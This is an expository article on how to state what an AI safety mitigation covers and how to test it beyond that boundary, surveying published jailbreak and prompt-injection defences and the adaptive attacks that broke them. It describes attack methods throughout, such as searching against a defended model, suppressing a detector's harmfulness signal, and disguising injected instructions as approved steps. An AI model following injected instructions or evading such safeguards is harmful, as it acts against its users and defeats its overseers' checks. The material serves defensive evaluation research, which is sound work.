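# Stating what an AI safety mitigation covers and testing it beyond that boundary

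## What a coverage boundary is and why one robustness figure hides it

An AI safety mitigation is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Developers tend to sum up how well one works in a single percentage, which can depend heavily on who is attacking. For example, researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley trained Meta-SecAlign, a version of the Llama language model, to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The paper *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that such attacks succeed 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents (models that act through tools such as email). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-examined the model along with eleven other defences. Its attacks, found by a program that searched for them against the defended model, succeeded 96% of the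 time on 80 cases from the same test.

Both figures are correct. Nasr and colleagues also reran one of AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, which succeeded 35% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 5% on Meta-SecAlign, so the training did help against that attack. The searching attacker succeeded against the ordinary model every time. Against that attacker, the training mainly raised the median number of tries before a first success, from 14 to 37.

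### The basic terms

Mitigations take several forms. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training set. A safeguard classifier is a model that reads inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a network computes while producing an answer) and flags or blocks the harmful ones.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and these make the model act against the user's wishes. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the planted task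 can be legitimate in itself, so a filter for harmful content may miss it.

Attacks that share a mechanism, such as role-play, encoding or persuasion over many turns, form an attack family. A static attack is fixed in advance, regardless of the defence. An adaptive attack is one that a person designs, or a program searches for, against the particular defence under test. Held-out attacks are those that developers keep out of the design, training and tuning of a defence so that they can test with them afterwards. A held-out attack can still be static, because keeping an attack out of development does not tailor it to the defence.

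The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated success criterion. A mitigation can easily reduce the ASR to zero by making the system much less useful. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter that makes the model choose in advance which tools it may use. On Llama-3.3-70B, the ASR fell to 0.00%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 75% to about 4%. For mitigations that block requests, the false-positive rate measures this loss of usefulness as the share of harmless requests blocked.

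A threat model describes the goal, knowledge, access and resources of the attacker the defenders have in mind. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Some attackers can inspect a model's weights and internal states, some see only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and some see only the finished text.

### What goes into one figure

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the attacks the testers tried, so it depends on their choices. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios. Scoring only the attacker's first message gave an ASR of 0–1%. With the same scenarios and models, allowing the attacker 15 rounds to adapt to earlier replies gave 8.3–19.0%.

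The totals were also a poor guide to where each model was weak. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Someone who used the totals to choose an agent for that kind of job would pick Opus, the more vulnerable model in that scenario.

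The test set-up affects the result even when the attack and the model stay the same. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 71% to 85% for one attack on one small Llama model, depending on details such as the formatting template and the numerical precision. A competent researcher might have picked any of these variants in good faith. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the result to 47%.

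A coverage statement is a written claim about which harms, attackers, channels (the routes by which an attack reaches the model) and configurations a mitigation is meant to handle, and how well. The coverage boundary separates the conditions the statement includes from those it leaves out. A test is inside coverage if the statement includes its conditions, and outside coverage otherwise.

### Trained on, claimed, tested

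People often call a mitigation "robust" without distinguishing what developers trained it on, what they claim it covers, and what anyone has tested it on. Meta-SecAlign is a good example for separating the three because Chen and colleagues documented all of them.

Chen and colleagues took a general collection of requests with accompanying text and inserted an unrelated instruction into the text, such as a question about the origins of yoga in a recipe request. They trained the model to prefer the answer to the real request. In nine out of ten examples, the inserted instruction was simply at the start or end of the text. In the rest, the inserted text imitated the end of one exchange and the start of another. The training set contained no agent tasks and no attacks made by searching for weak spots.

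Their claim is in some ways much wider. It covers agents that call tools and browse the web, as long as the user is honest and the software around the model correctly labels untrusted text, but it explicitly excludes jailbreaks. They tested on six prompt-injection benchmarks, where static attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. They also ran GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of text. It succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model, so their own results already included a figure far from 1.9%.

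The grid below shows how the three can overlap or miss each other.

| Kind of attack | Trained on? | Claimed? | Tested by its developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction planted in ordinary text | yes | yes | yes |
| An instruction planted in what an agent's tools return | no | yes | yes |
| Instructions spread over several messages that reinforce one another | no | not ruled out | no |
| Attack text found by searching against the defended model | no | unclear | yes, with frequent success |
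| A jailbreak by the user | no | no | no |

A low ASR is easiest to achieve when a defence is trained and tested on the same attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that such a test is likely to overestimate robustness, because the defence may have overfitted to that attack. The low AgentDojo figure is better evidence because Chen and colleagues trained on no agent tasks, but the attacks were still static.

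When a claim covers more than was tested, outsiders can test the rest. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer, evaluated Meta-SecAlign on 50 high-risk tasks. The model attempted the attacker's task in 52% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 32%.

### Refuting a claim and measuring a limit

A successful attack inside coverage refutes the claim. One outside coverage measures a limit, which may be well worth knowing, and refutes nothing that anyone claimed. (If the statement promises a rate, say no more than 2%, then one lucky attack is not enough for a refutation. The measured rate has to exceed the promised one by more than chance would explain.)

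Chen and colleagues assume that the surrounding software passes untrusted text to the model in a slot reserved for it. The 32% from *RedTeamCUA* counts against their claim if the screen's contents went into that slot, but the test was outside the claim's coverage if they went in alongside the user's words.

This way of measuring robustness comes from research on image classifiers. In the early 2010s researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it very slightly. To make the problem possible to study, they limited how much the attacker could change. Given an image x, the attacker may submit any altered image x′ whose distance from x is at most some small number ε, which is the boundary. A common version lets no pixel change by more than 8/255 of its range. Robustness can then be defined exactly, using the classifier's error on the worst permitted x′ for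 each image, averaged over all images. Testers usually can't compute the worst case exactly, so a published figure also depends on how hard they searched for it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke seven published defences of this kind and asked developers to define a realistic threat model. A year later, Carlini and colleagues made a precise threat model the first requirement for any defence, covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to contradict.

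Carlini and colleagues also held attackers to a defence's stated limits. Suppose a defence's developers claim it withstands changes up to a size of 1.5 in the L2 norm, which adds up changes across the whole image, and someone defeats it with changes that are small in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and colleagues call that useful research, because it shows that the system may have limited practical value, but they do not call it a break.

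Developers could shrink a coverage claim until no attack inside it works. Carlini and colleagues would rule out one way of doing this. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they want threat models to assume that the attacker knows how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would give the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to send it queries. A claim limited to attackers who have never heard of the defence might be true but would be nearly worthless, and a written boundary at least lets a buyer see that.

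If a mitigation has no coverage statement, or has one that doesn't address a given attack, nobody can tell whether the attack's success refutes the developers' claim or shows a limit of the mitigation. The 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured against Meta-SecAlign can be read either way. Chen and colleagues list among their limitations that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", which would make the 96% a measurement of a limit that the developers now concede. But the same paper's conclusion describes the model as robust enough for secure use in agents, a claim the 96% would refute.

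MELON, the defence that Zhu and colleagues built, has a different hole. It runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request swapped for a neutral one. If both runs make similar tool calls, the calls probably came from planted text, and MELON stops the agent. Against four static attacks the average ASR was 0.24% on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% on the Llama model with a search that had no explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% once the attacker knew the method in full. (A static attack in their rerun already succeeded 23% of the time, so adaptation does not explain the whole gap.)

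In Zhu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can plant text in what the agent retrieves but cannot see the inputs and outputs inside the agent. The model doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the second run. The search relied on feedback from the agent, which the threat model rules out, but an attacker could get that feedback by rehearsing on a copy, since the method and the Llama weights are public. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, the 95% is a refutation. The developers could have made it unnecessary to borrow that standard by stating whether their defense covers an attacker who knows about the second run.

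### Why language models made the boundary harder to draw

Chatbots have no neat equivalent of ε. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the difficulty to two changes: harm has no formal definition, and the attacker can type anything.

Whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful is a matter of judgement, whereas a misclassified image can be checked against a correct label. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Standards also differ between places, and Beyer and colleagues found that a widely used test set includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some jurisdictions. They suggest testing only on content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves the disputed cases unmeasured.

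Most studies use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model makes its own errors. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. A developer could also build the judge into the defence and reject whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score.

The limit on pixel changes made sense for image classifiers because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker turns a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. But a request for a weapon recipe should fail however the user words it, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Researchers have therefore mostly left the attacker unrestricted, and many also allow changes to the model itself through extra training. Some successes under such loose rules are meaningless,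 such as when a user pastes in harmful text and gets the model to repeat it.

Rando and colleagues report an opposing view, that jailbreaks are conceptually the simpler problem because certain outputs should never appear in any context. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. That seems right for drawing the boundary, since no single reply then crosses it. For scientific work, they prefer narrow, formally defined sub-problems like those the image researchers used. People who deploy a mitigation against real attackers cannot narrow the problem that far, so they have to define the boundary in ordinary language and accept some unclear cases. Prompt injection against agents is easier in one respect, because a program can often check whether the agent sent a forbidden email, but the range of text that might cause it to do so is still open-ended.

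## How often published robustness figures come only from attacks the defence was built for

There seems to be no census of defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections that records which attacks each published robustness figure is based on. Nasr and colleagues write that most of these defences are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and they cite eight works that relied on fixed sets of known prompts, but eight examples can't show how common the practice is. The available evidence is indirect: re-tests of hand-picked defences, an audit of shared benchmarks, and a manual count from a neighbouring field.

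### Twelve defences under new attacks

Nasr and colleagues released their re-test in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a major security conference, in 2026. They chose twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that its developers optimised to block jailbreaks.
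- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are safeguard classifiers that run alongside the model.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden key that the model has to repeat.

The team used four attack methods. The first, GCG, was used only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes a text, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions per case, and training on the scores improves its later proposals. The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, for up to 800 tries. The fourth method was a competition with $20,000 in prizes,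 which more than 500 people entered. No defence faced all four methods, because the team picked the ones they thought most likely to work. They checked successes by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to fool the scorer without the attack succeeding.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as would be expected from an undefended model. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and about 90% or more against three of the filters, but only 71% against PIGuard. The 96% against Meta-SecAlign and the figures for MELON also came from the search attack. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search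 attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For the defences that can be added to any model, though, Nasr and colleagues' own reruns on AgentDojo make the contrast less simple:

| Defence added | Static attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
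|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues contrast static attack success rates "as low as 1%" for the first two prompting defences with rates of more than 95% under search. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, which let only 5% of attacks through by itself. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack, so a static test on an ordinary model would have exposed the weakness.

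Results on GPT-5 Mini can be even more misleading, because the static attack failed against it every time, with or without a defence. A developer who built on that model and tested with that attack could report a 0% attack success rate for a defence that does nothing. Readers should first check the undefended rate on the same model, which would also be 0%.

The low and high figures are also measured differently. The static attack gets one fixed text per scenario, whereas the search succeeds on a scenario if any of up to 800 attempts works. The difference between the figures therefore combines the effect of adapting with the effect of trying more times, and Nasr and colleagues report no run in which a non-adaptive attacker gets 800 attempts. More attempts can raise the success rate a great deal even when the attacker stays the same. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt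 Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

MELON looks much better when scored per attempt. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. The remaining successes may be all that matters if an attacker needs only one. An operator who can ban an account after a few suspicious messages might care more about the lower success rate.

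### Whether the new attacks fell inside the claims

These results refute a developer's claim only if the claim covered the attacker used. For seven of the twelve defences, the table compares the developer's claim with that attacker. Its sources are Nasr and colleagues' descriptions of the defences, Chen and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' accounts of their own defences, and, for the original test of Circuit Breakers, Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

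| Defence | What it was meant to stop | What its developers tested | New attack | Inside the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests | Reinforcement learning and gradients, same benchmark | Probably |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Included an attack on the model's internal representation of its input | Reinforcement learning, through text | Probably |
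| StruQ | Planted text that forces a chosen phrase | Exactly that | Reinforcement learning, same goal and same place for the text | Yes, on goal and channel |
| Data Sentinel | Injections, including adaptive ones | Hand-made adaptive attacks and GCG | Reinforcement learning, on tasks from the same benchmark | Yes |
| Meta-SecAlign | Injections, including those in agents' tool results | Static attacks and GCG | Search | Unclear, since the paper's own statements conflict |
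| MELON | Injections in what an agent retrieves | Four static attacks | Search, with and without knowledge of the method | Unclear, since the attacker's knowledge is unstated |
| PIGuard | Injections | AgentDojo | Search that sees the filter's confidence score | Depends on whether an attacker could get the score |

Fewer of these defences were tested only on the attacks they were built for than the near-zero figures suggest. Data Sentinel's developers trained it against an adversary and then tried adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues also ran GCG. The attack on Circuit Breakers' internals gave the attacker more access than an ordinary user has. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler later changed three things about that attack and succeeded 100% of the time against both released models. In these cases the developers had tested beyond their training attacks but hadn't searched hard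 enough.

A fairer complaint about the re-test is that the search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could measure whether an attempt came closer to getting through. This seems reasonable for Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, since an attacker can run a copy of the filter. But Model Armor is Google's proprietary product, and an outsider may see only whether a message gets through.

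Computing power is another condition that the original claims may not have included. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of it to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours. A developer might reply that the defence was only meant to stop casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some value for that. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested several jailbreak defences with an attacker who optimises against each one. It is less critical, describing its test as harder than the ones the defences originally faced and its results as "not a correction of the original papers".

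That reading seems right where the original claim didn't mention adaptive attackers. But it is too lenient on the developers when their paper's abstract uses "robust" without qualification.

Nasr and colleagues also chose the twelve defences to cover a variety of techniques, and they left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to its plan before reading any untrusted text. Their attack was bound to fail against such designs in most of the selected scenarios. Leaving them out was a sensible way to avoid meaningless tests, but it removed some of the defences most likely to withstand attack. The failure of most of the twelve therefore doesn't show that most published defences would fail.

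### Other re-tests

The same thing had already happened repeatedly with image classifiers. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated images by attacking the particular statistic each one used. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more, and state that they did not select which results to present based on the attacks' outcomes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined nine defences that adjust themselves while running and found that every original paper had overestimated accuracy under attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that later analysis had defeated more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences. Most defences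 were never re-evaluated, though. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers that proposed a defence.

Before Nasr and colleagues' work, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked eight published defences against prompt injection in agents and got past each one more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

All of these studies are likely to share a publication bias, because attacks that break a well-known defence get published and failed attempts usually don't. Published re-tests therefore probably overstate how often defences fail, by an unknown amount.

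JBShield, a jailbreak detector, comes closest to a defence scored on the attack it was built for. It flags a prompt only if two patterns inside the model are both strong enough. One pattern separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates a particular family of jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Its developers set up the second pattern with sample jailbreaks from that family, so, as Derya and Sunar point out, the method implicitly assumes that the defender knows which family to expect.

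JBShield's developers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B against GCG-type attacks. They had also adapted GCG to the defence, changing its objective to weaken the harmfulness pattern and strengthen the jailbreak pattern. Derya and Sunar instead adapted it to push the harmfulness score below its threshold and suppress the internal signal that normally leads the model to refuse. Their version leaves the jailbreak pattern alone, because one low score is enough to escape detection. Over five configurations, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. Against the fuller version of JBShield, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Setting up the detector again with 10 to 50 examples did not remove the vulnerability.

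This attack was from the same family, on the same model, with the same kind of modification, so it seems clearly within JBShield's coverage. Derya and Sunar needed three successive designs because their simpler versions did not get past the defence consistently. A developer who stopped after one sincere attempt would have mistakenly reported the defence as "robust to adaptive attack".

They then propose their own detector, against which their best adaptive attack succeeds 7% of the time and takes 13 times as much computation. JBShield's developers had also attacked their own defence, so outsiders need to attack the new detector before anyone relies on the 7% figure.

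### Low figures that survived

Some defences, including Progent, have kept their low attack success rates under adaptive attack. Progent works "out of band", meaning that a program outside the model checks every tool call against a policy and refuses calls the policy doesn't allow, even if an injection has caused the model to make them. Its weak point is the language model that writes the policy and updates it as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues targeted that model with injections that presented the malicious action as a routine, already approved step.

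They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo three times. Without a defence, the standard static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, the static attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%.

The averages combine different results from three simulated workplaces. One had a 0% rate in every condition, defended or not, because the small model ignored injections when its job was to read and summarise. In the messaging tasks the rate fell from 10.8% under the static attack to 4.2% under the adaptive one, while in the banking tasks it rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is usually a poor attack, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that theirs was, because the polite disguise meant to fool the policy model probably made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They also used a single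 hand-written template, whereas Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 tries per scenario. Narisetty and colleagues are open about all of these limits, but their company builds security products on the out-of-band approach, which is a reason for some caution.

Progent's developers had reported rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, so two teams now agree on the range. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of ordinary tasks under attack, down from 45%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

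A result from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) points the same way. An AI attacker revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups, with more than 20,000 attacks in all. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually gave up its secrets. The one that held was a filter in ordinary application code that checks each reply before it reaches the user, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Stopping a known secret from leaving is a much narrower job than deciding whether the user really wanted an email sent.)

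Training the model may also work better than it used to. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that each of four adaptive attackers succeeded in at most 6.2% of scenarios against Haiku 5.5, a frontier model that its developer trained to resist injections. Leaving out the office-work scenarios raises the highest success rate to 10.5%. The attackers and budgets differ from those of Nasr and colleagues, so some of the gap between these figures and 96% may come from weaker attacks. The result is still the best recent reason to think that some low figures would stay low under a serious attack.

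### What the shared benchmarks leave out

Developers who don't want to rely on tests they designed themselves can use a public benchmark. This prevents the crudest kind of overfitting, but public benchmarks together cover fewer kinds of attack than one would expect from their number.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, catalogued attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a matrix. The four rows are attackers' aims: getting harmful output, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are ways of getting past a protection, such as persuasion, disguising the text or planting instructions in outside data. They then checked three widely used benchmarks to see which of the 24 cells those benchmarks test.

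HarmBench covers four cells, two of them only partly, and all four concern harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the same two other cells, hijacking tools and stealing information through planted instructions. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six cells. Iyer and colleagues say the three share no cells, but only HarmBench has no overlap with the others. Three more jailbreak benchmarks cover no additional cells.

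The six benchmarks cover only six of the 24 cells, but those cells hold about 80% of the 507 attack types in the catalogue. Of the 18 uncovered cells, four contain no catalogued attack and 14 contain attacks that none of the benchmarks tests for. None of the benchmarks tests for any form of service disruption, even though one published attack of that kind made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal, at the operator's expense.

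A good AgentDojo score is therefore evidence about only two cells of this matrix. Even there the evidence is weak, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and anyone building a defence can read them in advance. A developer can keep every test attack out of training and still test only a small part of the matrix.

Iyer and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the attacks from the papers and to classify nearly all of them. In a spot check, the model extracted 76 of the 85 attacks it should have, and those it missed tended to be obscure. People who checked 200 classifications judged 92% correct. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same 200 and chose the same cell only 80.5% of the time, so the boundaries between columns are unclear. The catalogue also has no entries under stealing information through planted instructions, a cell that two benchmarks supposedly test, which supports this conclusion.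 The papers came from a database with no published criteria for inclusion, and it contained eight of the 26 relevant attack papers that another survey cites.

These problems affect the contents of the matrix more than the main finding, because Iyer and colleagues assigned the benchmarks to cells by hand, using the documentation. They didn't look at how many defence papers rely only on these benchmarks.

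Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available safeguard classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right 85.3% of the time, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on newly written ones. These scores imply that about nine in ten prompts were public, which is why the overall score is close to the public-benchmark score. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

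*PIArena* (2026) compared prompt-injection defences across many benchmarks on one platform. Defences that did well on one benchmark often failed on others. An attack that adapts its strategy to the defence was more effective than the static attacks against nearly every defence.

### How to count

The closest thing to the missing census is a review of defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on these defences by hand, nearly all from nine leading conferences. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

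They nevertheless write in their introduction that developers "almost never" test against attackers who know about the defence. Both statements can be true only if many of the 58% discussed such an attacker without running the attack, or gave the attacker very little knowledge. Testing practices may also differ between backdoor research and jailbreak research.

Reviews of language-model security have counted other things. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found that 7 of 22 studies that attacked AI agents also tested a defence, and say they did not count how many of those tests were adaptive. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent under threat and how slowly the threat unfolds, and found no published defence for 7 of the 28 combinations. *Chasing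 Shadows* (2025) checked papers on language models and security for a list of common flaws. Data leakage, where test material appears in the training data, was one of the flaws found in more than a fifth of them.

At least some recent papers go beyond the older pattern of testing a defence only against the attacks it was built for. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains its defence on six kinds of static attack, tests it on five others, and then runs six adaptive attacks on a smaller set of 40 cases. Only a count of published papers could establish how typical this is.

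Such a count would need a list of papers to sample from. A reasonable list would include every paper from 2023 onwards, at a fixed set of conferences or as a preprint, that proposes a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection and reports an attack success rate. With 200 papers drawn at random, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Company documents about deployed safeguards should form a separate group, because many of those safeguards are never described in a paper. Requiring working code would distort the sample badly. *AutoAdvExBench* began with 1,652 papers possibly about image defences, narrowed them by hand to 211 distinct defences with code, and could reproduce 46.

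For each paper, two people would independently answer the same questions:

- Which attacker does the paper claim the defence resists? Where a paper doesn't state its assumption, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) advises reconstructing it from the account of the design. Coders should mark those answers as reconstructions.
- Which attacks influenced the design, training or tuning? *CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence for coding assistants, leaves out one attack family at a time when choosing its detection thresholds. The family could still have shaped the design, so this is only partly a held-out test.
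- Which test attacks belong to the same families as those? Names won't settle it, since Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 different names.
- Did anyone attack the finished defence adaptively, and with what knowledge, how many tries and how much computing power? A plain yes or no would put JBShield's original test in the same box as the attack that broke it.
- Which test produced the figure in the abstract? A paper can include an adaptive attack in an appendix and still advertise the static result.

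Answering the last question would show how often a published robustness figure comes only from attacks the defence was built for, which Abad and colleagues' 58% does not measure.

Two coders will agree on some papers by chance. If both answer "no adaptive test" for 80% of papers, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here, 86% observed agreement would give a κ of only 0.56. Iyer and colleagues had two people code 115 attacks and report 86.1% agreement on the cell, and a κ of 0.70 for the finer categories. Chu coded alone, without this check. Most disputes would probably be about what counts as adaptive, so the coders should settle that on a trial batch first.

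A census would still record only what developers chose to test. The natural next step is to re-attack a random subsample, using the same attackers and the same number of tries for every defence, and to publish the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. The results could be used to estimate how often a low reported attack success rate holds up, which can't be estimated from twelve hand-picked defences.

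## Writing the coverage statement

If developers write down their claim before they run any tests, others don't have to guess at it. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, recommends that developers write down two things before they gather evidence.

The first is a list of requirements. A developer can turn a rule from its own policies, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The Institute wants developers to also state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. The second is a plan that lists the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.

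A requirement like "safeguards must prevent cyber attacks" is a start, but read literally, it fails at the first successful attack. It also gives no budget, no configuration and no way of judging success. A coverage statement fills these in. (The Institute's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.)

### A complete example

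Heron is an invented classifier that guards an invented chatbot against requests for help with biological weapons. Its coverage statement fits on about half a page.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Reference | Heron 2.1 coverage statement, version 1. Fixed on 1 September 2026. Testing starts on 14 September. |
| Product | The company's consumer chatbot, build 4.3, with its standard system message and no tools. Heron reads every user message and draft reply, and withholds replies it scores above 0.7. |
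| Harm | Practical help with making, enhancing or releasing any agent on the attached list. Textbook biology, public-health advice and history are harmless. An annex sorts 40 borderline requests. |
| Attacker's goal | Usable answers to at least 8 of 10 secret questions that span the domain. |
| Knowledge and access | One person with a biology degree and ordinary paid accounts, who knows how Heron works but sees only the chatbot's replies. No scores, weights or fine-tuning. |
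| Budget | 40 hours, 2,000 messages across all accounts, or $500 of computing, whichever runs out first. |
| Inputs | Typed English or Spanish, up to 50 user messages per conversation. |
| Success criterion | Two biologists, working separately from a fixed rubric, both judge an answer correct and more specific than a standard textbook. |
| Claim | At most 5% of such attackers succeed. Heron blocks at most 0.1% of all harmless conversations, and at most 2% of harmless ones about biology. |
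| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, Heron, the threshold or the tools. |
| Exclusions | *Isolated answers*: the company judges that they add little to what a library offers. *Images and files*: the chatbot doesn't accept them. *Other languages*: the company has no qualified graders, so the chatbot declines biology questions in them. *The developer API*: another classifier guards it, under its own statement. *Teams and laboratories*: the company can't afford to test against them. *Stolen weights*: the security team handles theft. Anything that fits the items above and isn't excluded here counts as covered. |

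### The choices behind the items

"Biological weapons" is too loose a label for the harm, because a vaccine maker and an attacker may need the same laboratory method. The statement has to draw a line within the domain, and the right line depends on the product. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that a chatbot for novelists might allow content that a children's maths tutor should refuse. A list of agents is easy to check but misses any agent nobody listed. A rule about the kind of help has no such gap and leaves more to judgement. Heron combines the two and settles doubtful cases in an annex. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also work from written rules about content.)

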